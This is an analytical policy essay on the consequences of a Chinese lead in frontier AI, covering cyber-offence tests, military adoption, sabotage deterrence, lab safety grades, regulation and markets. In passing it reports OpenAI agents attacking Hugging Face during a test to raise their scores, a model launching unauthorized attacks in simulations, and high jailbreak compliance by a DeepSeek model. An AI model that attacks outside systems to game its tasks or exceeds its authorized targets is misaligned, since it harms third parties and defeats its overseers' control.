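A lead of a few months helps an attacker more than a defender. The attacker needs only one flaw on one unpatched machine and can exploit it the same day, while the defender gains nothing until users install the patch. Some gains outlast the lead, though. A patched flaw stays patched, and an intruder who gets into a network early may still be there after others catch up.

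#### How fast the ability grew

Seven months after those first tests, AISI tested OpenAI's newest models on Zero Energy, a network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. It had much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

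AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had planned. Even so, AISI says the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

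A thousand attacks of this difficulty would cost $168,000, at $168 each. A chip shortage would therefore hardly restrain Chinese hackers who had such a model, although it would limit a search through all of the world's important software.

A lead also matters more when progress is faster. In February AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the faster rate, a lab four months ahead can automate tasks 1.8 times as long as its rival can, and a lab seven months ahead can automate tasks 2.8 times as long. Later models improved faster than this trend. AISI also warns that we can't infer from the shrinking lag of open-weight models before spring 2026 whether they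 will match the jumps that came after.

Real attacks have changed more slowly than test results. Software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared by late September, when Martin (2026) reported on the debate in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected attacks to rise, because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can.

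Two months later the NCSC did see "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency blamed widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. Poorly protected organisations would therefore have suffered much of this harm whichever country held the frontier.

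### If a Chinese lab had come first

Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview before an American lab did, the Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. Chinese law makes that first access quite likely. Since September 2021, companies that do business in China have had to tell the industry ministry about software flaws in products they make or use within 48 hours of discovering them. That deadline usually falls before anyone has written a fix.

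*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) found that the industry ministry shares the reports with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and with China's national emergency-response centre for computer networks. The centre's partners, who also have access to the reports, include a known army contractor and the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still lists the rules as part of Chinese law. CircleID reports that later amendments to the cybersecurity rules added penalties for reporting dangerous flaws late.

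The Ministry of State Security also has its own database, to which 151 private companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. Glasswing's participants found more than five times the yearly total in under seven weeks. The counts are not strictly comparable, since Anthropic's may include unverified flaws, but the difference is large. A Chinese equivalent of Glasswing could have given the state thousands of unrepaired flaws, each within two days of discovery. The 2021 rules also forbid anyone from sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker, so a Chinese lab could have warned Microsoft about a flaw in Windows but not an American bank that uses it.

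This does not show what the state would have done with the list. Each flaw loses most of its value once users install a fix. Cary and Del Rosso also found signs of bureaucratic trouble, including a public database that in 2022 almost stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems. American agencies also keep flaws for their own use. The NSA kept one in Windows for years, until someone leaked its tool for exploiting the flaw and hackers used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack. But American companies don't have to report flaws to the government, so Washington does not automatically receive everything a lab finds.

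A Chinese lab might instead have published the model's weights. No state would then have had first access for long, and defenders would have had no head start. Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before releasing it, which suggests that at least one Chinese lab would now hesitate to publish such a model's weights.

### The People's Liberation Army

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), expects AI to change how countries fight. It calls the next stage "intelligentized" warfare. The stage before it is "informatized" warfare, in which networks and precise data decide the outcome. In an intelligentized war, AI would help to find targets, plan operations and direct large numbers of unmanned vehicles, and the side that made good decisions faster would have the advantage. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as on the horizon. Anthropic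 writes that PLA strategists see intelligentized warfare as their way to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it.

The PLA already buys commercial AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and found many private companies and universities among the suppliers. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen PLA tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek, while only one had mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek to drive itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that they said would take human planners 48 hours.

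Such documents are better evidence of demand than of ability. A tender shows what an office wants to buy, and a university that hopes for military funding has an incentive to make its system sound fast. Anthropic goes further and says that the PLA is procuring DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking, but it gives few details and is arguing for limits on China's access to chips. These buyers chose DeepSeek even though its models were months behind the frontier, because being able to download a model and run it on their own machines mattered more to them than having the best one.

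#### How slowly armies absorb AI

Chinese specialists often have less confidence in military AI than the doctrine expresses. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that experts worried about poor data, weak sensors and networks, and systems that commanders could not trust. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own and few chances to learn what fails in battle.

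The American record suggests that a military can field one useful AI program in months but takes most of a decade to reorganise around it. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone video with AI, and had software working in the Middle East by the end of the year. In 2024 it was still paying to spread Maven's successor to more of its commands.

Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that armed forces adopt an innovation slowly when it costs a lot or requires them to reorganise, and that the country that invents it may not be the one that benefits. Britain built the first true aircraft carriers, but the United States and Japan did more to make them the centre of naval war.

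Unreliability also delays military use. AISI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An officer who connects such a model to weapons needs to know that it will attack only authorized targets, and a higher score on general benchmarks does not show that.

China might still adopt AI faster than the United States does. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes America as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on using cheaper ones everywhere. Chan told Congress in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026) that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy rather than be the first to reach human-level AI. China also makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so it already has factories that the United States would have to build.

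Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In its second scenario for 2028, faster adoption shifts the military balance towards China even though Chinese models are slightly worse than American ones.

### Could a lead become decisive?

A lead of a few months would matter far more if AI greatly accelerated its own development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that AI systems doing AI research could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and that a small lead would then become an overwhelming military advantage. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with newer technology destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost very few soldiers.

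If the leader's research becomes ten times as fast, four months of work will produce as much progress as 40 months did before. Anthropic adds that advanced models will speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would also bring a lead in other technologies that armies use.

For this lead to decide a war or win one by threat, three conditions must hold. First, the acceleration has to be strong, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loop has only about 60% of the strength it would need to sustain itself. Second, the leader has to keep its methods secret while the gap opens. Third, it has to turn designs into equipment, which takes factories and testing. Software can shorten that process but not eliminate it.

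Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage especially hard to gain. China and the United States can each destroy the other's cities even after suffering an attack. To gain a decisive advantage, one country would have to remove the other's ability to retaliate, for instance by locating its submarines, stopping its missiles or disabling the systems that command them. Better software might help with all of these, but finding submarines across an ocean also takes a great many sensors.

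The argument applies less well to China than to the United States while the compute gap lasts, because American labs could run far more AI researchers than a leading Chinese lab and overtake it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If a decisive lead were possible, rivals might act before anyone achieved it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue that a state which sees a rival approaching AI dominance will sabotage the project. The state could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Because every state knows this, they argue, none should expect to gain from a race for dominance.

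Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think it already describes the position of the great powers. To make it more stable, they propose that states make clear which projects would provoke them and how they would escalate, and that states build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want tight controls to keep AI chips and model weights from terrorists.

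Critics doubt the analogy between mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, question whether sabotage would work reliably enough to deter anyone and warn that threatening it could make a crisis more dangerous. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM it must strike first, based on a guess about what a rival's software will soon be able to do. Acting early may start a war over a project that would have failed, but by the time the state is certain, it may be too late to act.

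The other difficulty, as Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, is that governments cannot easily tell how close a rival is. A Chinese lead would be hard to detect because it would probably rest on better methods, which satellite pictures do not show, instead of the largest data centres. Once a lab has published a model's weights, there is also nothing left to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states can deter one another without perfect information. That is true of deterrence in general, but a state that knows less is more likely to attack the wrong project.

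JPMorganChase points to an alternative, the "rideout" strategy that Frelinger and Mueller of RAND proposed in April 2026. The United States would prepare in case a rival attacks its AI projects or gets an AI-enabled military advantage first. This preparation would be useful whichever country led, and it does not depend on judging correctly how near a rival is to a breakthrough.

### The view from Beijing

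China already faces roughly the situation that Americans fear from a Chinese lead. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability that endangered China's critical infrastructure. Chen did not accuse anyone of having used either model against China, and did not mention China's own hacking, as Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Chen listed political security first among the dangers, because "hostile forces" could use AI to spread rumours cheaply.

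Other reactions in China were similar. According to JPMorganChase, some people called Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek", a shock like the one DeepSeek gave Americans in January 2025. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening swords when the other side "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". The Chinese government could easily see Glasswing as a programme that gave American companies, and perhaps their government, early knowledge of thousands of flaws in software that China also uses. The fixes also protect Chinese users, but only after the software makers release them.

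China also has some access to American models. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product, and said that two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. A lead in models therefore gives a country only a partial lead in access, unless the lab keeps the model from ordinary customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

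The American lead also gives China, for now, the stronger motive for the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, and the most valuable targets are in the United States.

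## What it would mean for safety, rules and markets

If a Chinese lab took the lead, the world's most capable model would probably come from a company that publishes less about the dangers of its models than the leading American labs do. Publishing less could reflect worse safety practice or only more secrecy, and outsiders often can't tell which.

### What the labs publish

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, averaged the grades within each of six domains, then averaged the domain scores. A score of 4.0 is an A, and 0 is an F.

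| Company | Home | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
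| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. Nationality explains only part of the gap, since xAI, the maker of Grok, scored below two of the Chinese companies. Mistral, which is subject to the EU's strict AI law, came last.

The index mostly measures what companies disclose, so a lab that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing would still get a bad grade. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's questionnaire. The index leaves out Moonshot, which makes the strongest Chinese models. One of its indicators gives companies credit for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

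The difference is clearest in frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Most cover hacking, highly autonomous behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). All five American companies in the index had published a framework, but none of the three Chinese companies had. The reviewers described relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity". They were also unimpressed by the American frameworks, some of which lack measurable thresholds or don't make clear who can stop a release.

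Few Chinese labs publish tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic writes that only three of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation by 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. In the 2026 index, Alibaba got credit for saying more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. None of the nine companies had run a trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people do something dangerous.

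Chinese models have also been easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model from May 2025, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. It also cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused CBRN requests far less often than American frontier models did. Neither result covers models Chinese labs released in the second half of 2026.

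The public sees little of some AI testing in China. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. It rated one "controllable", three low-risk and nine medium-risk, and presumably rated the other two worse. But CAICT published most of its results without naming the models, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains, so customers can't use those results to choose a safer model.

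Chinese labs have begun to change their safety practices. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reports in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and that ByteDance set up a safety department. Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing data related to hacking from the model's training text and reinforcement learning, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company says it doesn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It could still publish any ability that a closed model already has without breaking that promise. Even with that data removed, K3.1 Pro did well in AISI's cyber tests.

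### Chinese regulation and the *Qiushi* essay

Chinese labs work under binding rules that most American labs don't face. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many of their chatbots to the public. According to Concordia AI, China has so far added AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a single AI law. It has also banned AI companions for minors (Concordia AI, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

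Many of these rules concern the content a model produces. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Chinese state's idea of AI safety includes protecting the Party's political control. A model could therefore meet Chinese safety requirements by avoiding forbidden topics, even if nobody had checked whether it could help someone make a weapon.

Chinese officials now pay more attention to extreme risks. A major state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's description of the think tank's report. In February 2026 CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, and the country's main AI standards body has set up a working group on AI safety, according to another issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. In September China's AI regulator drew attention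 to loss of control and to the misuse of AI in biology.

The strongest official language so far appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay signed Qing Yuan, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that conflict with what people expect and perhaps threaten human survival.

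According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the blogger notes that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view, and that Qing Yuan doesn't call for slower development. The essay also doesn't require labs to do anything. It is stronger evidence that Chinese officials can now discuss existential risk openly than that DeepSeek will test its next model differently.

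### American incidents

American labs have had the more serious known accidents. During a test in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to get higher scores on their tasks. An independent investigation published the details in late August, according to Huxiu. Huxiu's *“AI毁灭人类”警报拉响* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at full speed for long.

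The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. All four had banned military uses of their models but later sought defence work. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. US officials accuse leading Chinese companies of military ties too, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny.

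These incidents don't prove that American labs are more careless. Their agents are more capable and so can do more damage, and American companies and outside investigators publish more of what goes wrong. A similar accident at a Chinese lab might never become public. If that lab led the field, other countries would know less about how the most capable models fail.

### If the leading model were open-weight

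So far the frontier models have been closed, which has given defenders a few months to repair software before the best open models catch up. If the leading model were open, defenders would not have those months.

The lab also could not take the model back. It could not block abusive users, watch for suspicious requests or add better safeguards on other people's copies, and anyone with enough hardware could train the existing safeguards away. Developers differ in how they justify a release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes one developer that based a release on its own safety criteria. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

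There is a good case for openness too. Independent researchers could examine the world's best model directly instead of trusting its maker's account. Start-ups, schools and governments could run it without asking permission, and no company or state could cut them off. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

A Chinese lab that took the lead might not publish its weights. A lab gives its model away partly to win users from better-known rivals, and it has less reason to do so once it is ahead. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs are already moving towards keeping their best models private.

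Beijing would also have a say in how Chinese models are released abroad. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the controls would cover transferring a model's weights or installing it on foreign servers, but not foreign customers' use of it through a website or an app. Days later, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same account as saying that AI companies can continue "as usual".

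In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, Graham Webster infers that Chinese officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. All three were behind the American frontier, so their release gave foreign governments little they could not already get. Officials would find it much harder to decide whether to allow the open release of a Chinese model that could find flaws no other model could.

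### Race pressure

Anthropic argues that if Chinese models are level with American ones or just behind, labs in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman formalised this worry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, safety work slows a lab down, so a lab that wants to stay first can do only as much of it as its lead allows. A lab four months ahead of its nearest rival can spend up to four months on precautions and still release first, but a lab level with its rival can't spend any time on them.

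Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, but American labs could use most of it for safety only if they agreed among themselves to wait or a law made them all wait. An American lab's nearest rival is usually another American lab. A second American model matched Claude Mythos at hacking within about a month, so a lab that wanted to stay first could use only about a month for extra caution, however far behind China was.

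China does influence the American debate. Some of the labs that weakened their promises to pause made their new promises conditional on what competitors do. *People around the world see a winner on AI* quotes a warning from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, that the United States could lose the race to China if it creates "an FDA for AI" (a regulator that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines). People who oppose regulation for other reasons can make this argument whatever the size of the gap between American and Chinese AI.

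The opposite argument is that a large American lead would also be dangerous. A lead gives a lab time to be cautious, but the lab can also use that time to build faster. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, yet American labs have still weakened their commitments.

A large lead may also provoke countermeasures. In *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan argues that repeated rounds of export controls and exclusive clubs of countries have reduced trust between major powers, and that these powers therefore make little progress on controls on military AI and joint risk assessments. China has an obvious interest in that conclusion, since it wants the export controls lifted. But Chan, who supports some export controls, also thinks they pushed Beijing into a national effort to make its own chips.

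The two arguments lead to different advice on cooperation. Anthropic thinks safety talks with China will go best when the United States is far ahead, because it will then have more influence. Chan wants the two countries to consider common safety protocols and channels for sharing information while they compete. One reason is that a criminal could divide a task between American and Chinese models so that no single company saw enough to become suspicious.

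A pause in AI development would be harder to agree on. The Future of Life Institute notes that the American labs that say they would support one would do so only if rivals in both countries stopped at the same time, under terms each side could verify. If the United States were two years ahead, such a deal would keep China behind, and Beijing would have little reason to sign. If the two were level, neither would give up a lead, but each would have more to lose if the other cheated.

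Events in 2026 give some support to Chan's approach. The American and Chinese governments began an AI dialogue in May, when Chinese models were only months behind. On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs points out that China's record of the meeting adds little detail, so this is only a start. A larger American lead might have produced a better agreement or none.

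Some influential people in both the United States and China want to slow down. Ferguson (2026) reports disapprovingly in *AIpocalypse Now* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for slower progress and for coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI researcher and one of the index's seven reviewers, told the People's Daily (2026) that it would be better to go a little slower and get safety right.

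### Norms and automated repression

Anthropic also argues that the countries whose labs build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for everyone else. A leading lab decides what its models will refuse to do, and governments that depend on those models have a reason to support the lab's home country when they negotiate international rules.

Anthropic's main fear is automated repression. Dictators have always needed people to watch, arrest and sometimes shoot others, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A dictator with AI systems that read every message and identify every face would need far fewer people. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance. Anthropic expects frontier AI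 to make such systems cheaper and more widespread, and warns that China exports them to other autocracies.

Automated repression is a real danger, but it is a weaker reason to care who holds the frontier. China built its surveillance system in Xinjiang without the world's best language models. A police force that wants to read millions of messages needs a cheap, adequate model and enough chips to run it, and a model from last winter would probably be good enough. An American lead of a few months therefore would not prevent automated repression in China, though limits on chips could reduce its scale.

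A lab's home country also doesn't determine what its models do. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions the original avoided, and published the result. A democratic government can ask for powers that worry a lab, as when the Pentagon refused Anthropic's request for a guarantee against mass surveillance of Americans.

Countries can influence AI rules without having the best models. The EU passed the first comprehensive AI law although no European lab was at the frontier. China helped found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, when its models were behind the frontier. Xi also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, Xinhua reported.

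A Chinese lead would probably give these efforts more weight. Chinese officials say they do not want to impose one set of rules. A follow-up article in *Qiushi* calls for AI to stay under human control, but also for each state to choose rules that fit its own conditions. It suggests that countries cooperate first on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. Letting each state choose its own rules would suit governments that want to use AI against their critics.

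### How other countries see the two powers

The consultancy Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Clear majorities in 11 of them, including Canada, Britain and France, thought China was ahead in AI, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. But respondents rated China higher on ability than on trustworthiness.

Americans also doubt their own country's position. In June 2026, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*. Pew Research Center (2026) also found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for the United States to lead. If prestige depends on who people think is ahead, China already has some of the benefits of leadership, and an actual lead might change opinion less than expected.

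Governments and companies also have to think about access. In June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its release. The model was public again by mid-July, but a foreign hospital or bank that relied on it would have had good reason to keep a downloadable alternative. Relying on Chinese models is risky too, because Beijing could restrict future releases, though it could not recall weights that a customer had already downloaded.

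### Downloads, prices and American chips

By some measures, Chinese companies already lead the market for open models. Alibaba's Qwen models have had 942 million downloads on Hugging Face, against 476 million for Meta's Llama, according to UC Today. Chinese models account for more than 60% of the traffic among the ten most popular models on OpenRouter. But one automated system can download the same model many times. OpenRouter also handles only 1–2% of the world's language-model traffic, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026). The leading American labs still earn far more than the Chinese start-ups.

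Low prices explain much of the popularity. In September the best open model was two points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index at 30% of the price, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The figures come from a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, whose technology chief described it as partly advocacy for open models. In *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026), Zhou Li writes that some Chinese models cost less than a tenth as much per token as comparable American ones. But prices per token can exaggerate the savings. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses so many tokens that a fifth of the price per token would mean about a third of the price per task.

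Developers in Mozilla's survey of 1,494 people reported trouble getting open models into production, and closed models remained better at reasoning and complex agent work, according to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*. A Chinese lead would close that performance gap but would not make open models easier to put into production.

American companies also profit when people use Chinese models. At least 16 companies outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, as Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) report in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. American companies design nearly all of the world's data-centre AI chips, and three American companies control more than half of the cloud market. The new rule on remote access limits how much compute Chinese companies can rent, but it doesn't stop an American company from running a Chinese model for its own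 customers.

Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick see a contradiction in American policy, because the data centres that Washington promotes abroad help Chinese models spread. For the same reason, a Chinese lead in models would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic much more than Nvidia or Amazon. If the leading model were open, its maker might earn little from the lead.

A customer that runs a Chinese model in an American data centre keeps its data out of China but is still exposed to the effects of the model's training. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The security firm CrowdStrike reported the same year that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe flaws in 19% of ordinary cases, and in 27% when the request mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that this was deliberate,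 and it could be a side effect of political training. Customers would find such a side effect harder to detect than a refusal.

### Invention and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power less by inventing a technology than by spreading it through their economies. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers because it trained many ordinary engineers and used new machine tools across many industries. If AI is a similar general-purpose technology, a country's power will depend more on how widely its economy uses AI than on whether its labs lead at the frontier.

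A simple calculation shows the appeal of this view. If the share of companies making serious use of AI rises by five percentage points a year, a country whose models are five months behind trails its rival by about two points. If its adoption then grows only a fifth faster than its rival's, it catches up in about two years.

Europe provides some evidence for Ding's argument. Zhou notes that only 13% of EU companies use AI, a far smaller share than in China or the United States, although European companies can buy American models and download Chinese ones. Something other than the quality of the best model is clearly holding most of them back.

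The thesis is less useful for predicting which country will win. Chan describes a Chinese strategy that fits it well, with national programmes to put AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. But Ding has argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and the United States has more cloud capacity and more money. In Mozilla's survey, 89% of respondents in Greater China and East Asia had adopted open-source AI, compared with 70% in Western Europe. The respondents were developers, so the survey is weak evidence about ordinary companies or productivity.

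Ding's historical cases also involved technologies that took decades to spread. Hacking and AI research may be exceptions, because a few months' lead can matter in both. Ding's argument is persuasive for ordinary economic growth, but it doesn't make compute less important. A country that wants AI in every office and factory needs chips to run it, and China is short of those too.
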